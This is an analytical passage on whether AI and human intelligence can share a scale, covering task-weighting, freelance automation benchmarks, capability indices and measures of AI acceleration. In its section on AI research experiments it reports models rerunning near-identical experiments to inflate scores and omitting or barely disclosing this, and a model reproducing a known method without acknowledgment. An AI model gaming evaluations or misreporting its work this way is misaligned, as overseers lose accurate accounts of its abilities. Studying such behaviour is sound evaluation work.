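The blog post *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* argues more narrowly that people and AI cannot share a one-dimensional scale, because no person has a mixture of skills like that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the post's example, the model wrote 401 words when asked for a text of exactly 269. It could program in several languages and write letters in German and Japanese, but had needed hundreds of hours to finish a Pokémon game.

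One commenter challenged readers to speak for exactly 269 words without counting, and another reported that OpenAI's o3, a newer model, had managed the writing task. A third accepted that a single scale describes current models badly, but expected them to go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years, so that the unevenness would hardly matter on a graph of a longer period. This is a fair defence of using one scale to sketch the overall trend, but it does not help place a model partway through the transition, when it is better than people at many things and worse at many others.

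In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose measuring generality instead of intelligence. They argue that a model can perform well on many tasks without any single property that explains its success, so researchers do not need to assume that one exists. They also compared models' scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles with their ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer, and found that the two were not closely correlated.

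Their basic measure of generality is a model's expected performance over a range of tasks. This measure does not assume a hidden ability, but it still has the problem of weights, because someone has to decide which tasks to include and how often to count each one. The same kind of average put the chatbot ahead of the robot in one row of the table and behind it in another.

Dhar and colleagues also measure how success changes with difficulty. Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 2. One model solves every task up to 1 and nothing harder, while another solves half the tasks at every level. Both solve 50% overall, but the first is more predictable. Their second measure, which is 1 divided by the spread of a model's successes across difficulty levels, is about 3.5 for the first model and 1.7 for the other. A model that solved every task would get only about 1.2, even though it is better than both,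 so the measure describes the pattern of a model's successes and cannot rank models by ability.

### Rankings that need no weights

Some minds rank above others however the tasks are weighted. An improved robot that scored 0.95 on language tasks and 0.8 on physical ones, for example, would beat both the chatbot and the old robot on both kinds of task. Neither the chatbot nor the old robot ranks above the other in this way, because each is better at one kind of task. Mathematicians call such an ordering a partial order, because it can leave some pairs unranked.

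A partial order also needs no units, because it only requires knowing which mind does better on each task. But the list of tasks must be limited. Leike and Hutter proved that if the list includes every environment a computer could simulate, no agent does at least as well as another in all of them and better in some. For any two agents that behave differently, some environment rewards what one does and punishes what the other does.

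The longer a list of tasks is, the less likely one system is to beat another on all of them, even if every task is realistic. Suppose one system has a 99% chance of beating another on each task, independently of the rest. Its chance of winning on all of 100 tasks is 37%, and on all of 1,000 tasks it is about 1 in 23,000. A strict partial order may not even rank people above chimpanzees, because, as a commenter on *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* pointed out, a chimpanzee is probably better at choosing a safe route through the trees.

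A more practical rule ranks one system above another if it does better on nearly all tasks. This rule again requires weighting the tasks, but the exact weights often matter little. If a system wins 99 tasks out of 100 by 0.1 points each and loses the remaining one by 0.5, the other system can score higher overall only if that one task carries more than a sixth of the total weight. Most reasonable people would reject such a weighting unless the task was exceptionally important.

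### "Smarter" as a rough direction

Scott Alexander (2023) argues in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* that intelligence can be a useful idea without being a precise quantity. He compares it to strength. Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother because he would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling and nearly anything else that takes strength. Whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger may have no objective answer, since one might win at boxing and the other at lifting. Similarly, Einstein was smarter than a toddler, but there may be no fact about whether he was smarter than Beethoven.

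On this view, a concept like strength is shorthand for many abilities that tend to go together. If arm strength were unrelated to grip strength or to winning fights, people could reasonably drop the word "strength". Alexander notes that scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT correlate at 0.72, close to the 0.76 correlation between the grip strengths of a person's two hands. The SAT correlation is a good reason to keep the word "intelligence" when talking about people.

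The argument is weaker across species. Alexander observes that people do better than chimpanzees, cows and fish on both parts of the SAT. But a fish would score zero on any written exam, so almost any two exams would correlate in a group that included people and fish. His better evidence is that animals with more neurons and longer childhoods tend to do well at many different tasks, except where a species has evolved a special skill. He also argues that AI models have improved across a wide range of tasks as their size and training data have increased, so a rough idea of "smarter" has been useful for building them.

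Alexander's position is compatible with much of what Chilson and Schwitzgebel say. He does not think close cases have an objective ranking, and they accept that a chess program is narrower than a person on almost any plausible measure. The three disagree mainly about how often clear cases arise. The single word "intelligence" is good enough if AI models differ from people as Tyson does from a grandmother, but it hides important differences if they differ as Einstein does from Beethoven. In either case, the rough concept ranks minds without measuring how far apart they are.

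### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In December 2025, two leading AI researchers disagreed in public about whether general intelligence exists. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that the term makes no sense because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised. He said that people only think they are general, and gave chess as an example of a task they are terrible at because they cannot remember and search through enough possible moves.

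Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that brains and large AI models can in theory learn anything a computer can calculate, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

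Both can be right, since LeCun was talking about what people do well and Hassabis about what they could learn. Hassabis's argument also does not help rank minds. An old laptop with unlimited time and memory could run any program that a supercomputer can, but nobody would call the two equally powerful. Ranking systems that can all learn anything in theory requires comparing how well they learn particular tasks with limited resources, so the ranking again depends on which tasks are chosen.

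*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) has since proposed replacing the idea of human-level general intelligence. The new goal is a system that can learn to exceed people at any important task they do, and can also do useful things they can't. This goal no longer assumes that human intelligence is general, but someone still has to decide which tasks are important.

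LeCun rejects general intelligence but still distinguishes intelligence from skill. In 2026, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, he suggested that current language models are not intelligent, because real intelligence appears when someone solves new problems without prior training. This view, which is close to Chollet's, does not require a single scale, since a mind might adapt quickly to new problems in mathematics but slowly to those in a kitchen.

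## Whether comparison task by task is enough to judge progress toward superhuman AI

The LessWrong commenter argued that a "real intelligence" hardly matters as long as the tasks are useful, and proposed asking only whether an AI does a given job better than people do, without ranking whole minds. The commenter is right about tasks that someone has listed and tested. If a program beats the world chess champion, we don't need a theory of intelligence to conclude that it plays chess better than people do.

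But people usually also use task-by-task comparisons to guess how AI will do at jobs nobody has tested, how fast it is improving, and how far it will go beyond the best humans.

### Paid projects as a test

The Remote Labor Index applies the commenter's idea to paid work by giving AI agents the instructions for projects that freelancers have already completed, such as 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements and web apps. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. Half of the projects took a professional more than 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's Chinese news report *AI打工大排行* (2026). Human evaluators compare each AI result with the professional's work. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

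When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent's rate was 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety tested Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026 and reported 15.8% in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Out of 240 projects, those rates correspond to 6, 38 and 99.

Better models probably explain only part of the rise. By mid-2026, the agents ran in stronger software, had up to 24 hours per project, and worked with a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project instead of the default $50.

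Even a direct comparison with a person requires a competent judge. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator. Its 3D model was crude and had no textures, which an evaluator could discover only by opening the file. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge calibrated on older models. The judge put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, while human evaluators gave it 6.3%.

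How close Fable 5.2's rate of 41.3% is to a freelancer's depends on how strict the evaluators are. Suppose a second group of equally good freelancers did the same projects. If the evaluators always picked the better of the two pieces of work, the second group would win about half the time. If they asked only whether a client would accept the work, the second group might pass nearly every time. A rate of 41.3% therefore does not mean that Fable 5.2 is 41.3% of the way to matching a freelancer.

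### Famous proofs and failed research

AI's results in 2026 were very uneven. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours, and that a mathematician disputed the credit for the method. In November, OpenAI released a proof that settled how many steps computers need to multiply very large matrices, a question researchers had worked on for decades.

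Models did much worse at inventing a new way to train AI. In an experiment described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to improve the later stages of a language model's training, and gave each 3,000 hours on specialised AI chips. Epoch compared their results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

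On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method also slowed training, and adjusting for this lowers the figure to 15%. Fable 5 reached about 2%, which is effectively no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments so that luck would raise their scores. Fable 5 mentioned this only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention it.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions that people had already answered in work not yet published. The original researchers graded the agents' papers and rejected them, as MINT Research explains in *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026).

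The "deep" reading of the general factor attributes success on all tasks to one underlying ability. In its strongest form, it predicts that systems able to solve famous mathematical problems will also be good at inventing training methods, so these results count against it. On the "contingent" reading, models are good at whatever developers pay to improve, so uneven results are expected. But few skills would be worth more to an AI company than AI research, so underinvestment is probably not the whole explanation.

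Feedback may explain more, because a computer can check a formal proof quickly and with certainty, while testing a new training method requires expensive experiments whose results vary by chance. A model could therefore improve faster at mathematics than at AI research even if both relied on the same general ability. The two cases also differ in effort, since OpenAI used thousands of agents on a single problem. Epoch tested only one invention, which is too few to show how good models are at AI research in general.

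It is hard to tell whether newer models have narrowed the gap, because the two that Epoch also tried, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method in training. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding that method without acknowledging it, and it still fell short of the original. This suggests that carrying out a known idea was still difficult, but it doesn't show whether models have become better at having ideas. Testing that would require another invention that the latest models have not seen.

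Models do better when the goal is narrow. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on one chip. Fable 5 beat the existing record. After every attempt, the model could check its progress by looking at how long training took.

AI can also speed up research even if it can't complete a project alone. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* explains that AI agents now write code, run experiments and sometimes test their own ideas, while people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

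### Predicting results on untested tasks

Past results help with a new task only if we know which old tasks the new one resembles. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to measure that resemblance. *Nature* published the work in April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

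Eighteen scales rate what a question demands, each running from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long the task is. A separate rating shows how hard the answer is to guess. For example, a story about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has secretly moved might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for arithmetic. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of these questions, its ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with the consensus of five people.

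Fifteen language models then answered the questions. A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because it falls short on the second scale. Someone who compared only the averages, 2.25 for the model and 1.25 for the question, would predict success.

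To test the method, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict from the ratings which questions a model would get right. They compared it with two programs that used the text of the questions. The table shows how often each program predicted a higher chance of success on a question the model got right than on one it got wrong. Guessing would give 50%.

| What the program had to predict | Ratings | Text, using a language model | Text, using word statistics |
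|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 83.9% | 84.0% | 80.5% |
| New tasks | 81.0% | 78.8% | 74.0% |
| New benchmarks | 74.7% | 69.2% | 48.0% |

The ratings helped most on new benchmarks, where word statistics were useless. But predictions there were less accurate for the reasoning models, and accuracy was only 71% for OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study. This is probably because the collection contained few questions hard enough to challenge such models. Today's models are much stronger than o1, so the method needs harder questions to remain useful.

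Microsoft's *ADeLe* describes its predictions on new tasks as about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o. In the 2025 version of the paper, 88% is GPT-4o's result on new questions from familiar tasks, and the figure for new tasks is 85%. Neither figure is the share of correct predictions. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been right 71% of the time.

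The ratings also help explain why researchers disagree about whether AI can reason. Microsoft reports that the same model can score above 90% on one reasoning test and below 15% on another, because the second is much more demanding.

A single score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) cannot predict which questions a model will fail, because the score is the same for every question. It is more useful for predicting which of two models will do better on a new test. In Ho and colleagues' data, it accounts for about 85% of the variation in METR's time horizon, measured in doublings, but large errors are still possible. If models typically differ from the average by three doublings, predictions will typically be off by about 1.2 doublings. A model with a predicted horizon of two hours might then have an actual horizon of 50 minutes or four and a half hours.

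The time horizon does not predict success on the freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. The models could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but in minutes they finished some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours. A client could not have used a model's time horizon to decide which projects to give it.

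The ECI ranked the leading models in the same order as the freelance projects did. Fable 5.2 scored a few points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the ECI, and in Anthropic's comparison their automation rates on the projects were 41.3% and about 21%. But no one could have inferred from the ECI scores alone that Fable 5.2 would complete about twice as many projects.

A collection of one-off tasks may also leave out much of what a job requires, such as learning from mistakes. This could be one reason the models Hong tested fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test from July in which models played a complex board game repeatedly and showed little sign of learning from experience.

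The commenter is therefore right that making predictions doesn't require a single "real intelligence", but predicting success on untested tasks does require some theory of what tasks have in common. Zhou and colleagues found that as few as six of their ratings predicted success nearly as well as all of them. This suggests that a handful of abilities is enough to achieve most of the available predictive accuracy, though it does not show that models have six separate abilities.

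### Judging the speed of progress

The commenter thought that comparing models with people would show how fast models are approaching superhuman ability. The freelance projects show why that pace is hard to judge this way. The table gives the monthly pace of improvement, calculated in three ways from the best rates in October 2025, July 2026 and November 2026.

| What improves | October to July | July to November |
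|---|---|---|
| Automation rate, in percentage points | 1.7 per month | 6.4 per month |
| Automation rate, as growth | 26% per month | 27% per month |
| Odds of success (projects completed divided by projects failed), as growth | 28% per month | 39% per month |

The speed of progress nearly quadrupled, stayed about the same or rose moderately, depending on the row. A company that wants to know how many projects it can hand over should use percentage points, because each project counts equally for that purpose. The choice of measure is much less clear for someone who wants to know how fast AI is becoming more capable.

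At least one company's safety policy depends on a measurement of this kind. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In November 2026, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. The range of uncertainty is roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*), so the true figure could be on either side of the threshold.

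METR's evidence included a doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress on the ECI. If each point at the top of that scale represented half as much improvement as a point lower down, the doubling would disappear. Benchmark results alone cannot rule this out. METR also had access to internal evidence that does not depend on the ECI, but Anthropic redacted much of it. Cotra warns that naively extrapolating a compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year, so even a modest error in the estimated pace could matter a great deal.

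Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) took a more cautious approach, fitting several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checking how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration. This method is good for forecasting a particular measure, but it cannot establish the pace of capability itself, which depends on the choice of scale.

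Time horizons are also hard to measure for the newest models. When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on its software tasks, the result depended heavily on how METR scored the attempts.

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by measuring time, for example how long a research team needs to finish comparable projects with and without AI. A team that finishes in half the time is twice as fast, whatever scale is used to measure capability. The result would still apply only to that kind of project.

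### Going beyond the best humans

The automation rate cannot rise above 100%. If it kept growing by 27% a month, it would reach that limit in less than four months and then stop, even if the models kept improving. Even a perfect score would not show that the models are superhuman, because work that only equals a freelancer's counts as a success.

Some tasks have natural units that continue past the human record, but those units can be just as hard to interpret. The school method of multiplying two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns takes about *n*³ steps. Decades of human work lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. According to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), OpenAI's AI-generated results lowered it to 2.25 and proved that no method can go lower.

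By this measure, people achieved 84% of the possible reduction and AI achieved the last 16%. Considering only the exponent, for matrices with a million rows, the human improvements cut the number of steps by a factor of about 6,000 and the AI improvement by a factor of about five. But people had failed to find the smaller improvement. Because the AI's result is the best possible, even a far more capable future AI could not improve on it.

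Chess has a similar limit, because the best programs rarely make clear mistakes and so usually draw with each other. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis says tournament organisers get around this by starting games from unbalanced positions. The programs would never reach these positions by themselves, so it is unclear whether such tournaments still measure ability at ordinary chess.

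Comparing AI with the average person does not help much either. Lewis asks how long an average physicist would have needed to discover general relativity in 1915. Perhaps no amount of time would have been enough. A system could therefore work 100 times as fast as an average expert and still be unable to do what the best experts can.

The number of agents also makes the comparison harder. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours adds up to 880,000 hours, or about 100 years of continuous work by a single agent. The Navier–Stokes project took very little calendar time, but this does not show that one agent thinks faster or better than one mathematician. Total output matters more than the ability of each agent to someone who wants to know what an AI company can accomplish, but anyone comparing minds has to separate the two.

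### Concrete indicators

Lewis recommends replacing questions about general capability with narrower ones wherever possible. Someone who wants to know whether AI is a major cybersecurity risk can look at attacks, insurance premiums, newly found software flaws, test results and experts' reports. These may support different conclusions, but most of them can be interpreted without a scale of intelligence.

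Lewis considers economic indicators the least bad option for a broad summary. Few people would know whether to worry if the ECI reached 300, but everyone would understand a doubling of unemployment. The price customers will pay for a better model also shows how much they value the improvement, though not how much more capable the model is.

The main objection is that economic effects come late, and Lewis concedes that they may be of little use as an early warning. AI companies' revenue and investment have grown roughly exponentially, while effects on employment have been hard to detect. Businesses need time to change how they work, and regulations or a lack of demand can add to the delay. If progress were as fast as in Cotra's extrapolation, the employment figures could come too late to act on.

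Economic trends can also mislead when extended too far. A commenter on Lewis's essay calculated that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its current pace, it would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years. Dollars are a good unit, but using them does not make this forecast believable.

Tests on realistic work, such as the freelance projects, are a useful compromise. They can show what AI can do before businesses adopt it, and the standard is whether a client would accept the work. Another commenter described plans for a panel that will answer concrete questions about changes in AI every quarter. The organisers will combine the answers into a probability that AI is close to a defined threshold, and will publish how much the panel disagrees. A probability has a clear meaning, but the commenter acknowledged that they had not worked out how to choose the threshold.

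### Claims that AI is "nearly" or "far beyond" human

Anyone assessing a claim that AI is "nearly" human at a job should first find out which people the testers compared it with and how a second competent person would have scored. The budget, the software and whether the model could have seen the answers also matter. If the claim covers the whole job, the assessor should ask how the testers chose the tasks and whether the job also requires learning over months.

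A claim that AI is "far beyond" humans should specify how the gap is measured. It could mean that the AI is faster, cheaper or more reliable, or that it finds things no person could. An AI might be far ahead in one of these respects and behind in another. If the claim is about general capability, the assessor should check whether the gap would still look large on another reasonable scale.

Fable 5.2 failed 141 of the 240 freelance projects. Someone who says that AI is nearly as good as a freelancer should also be willing to predict which of those projects the next model will complete.
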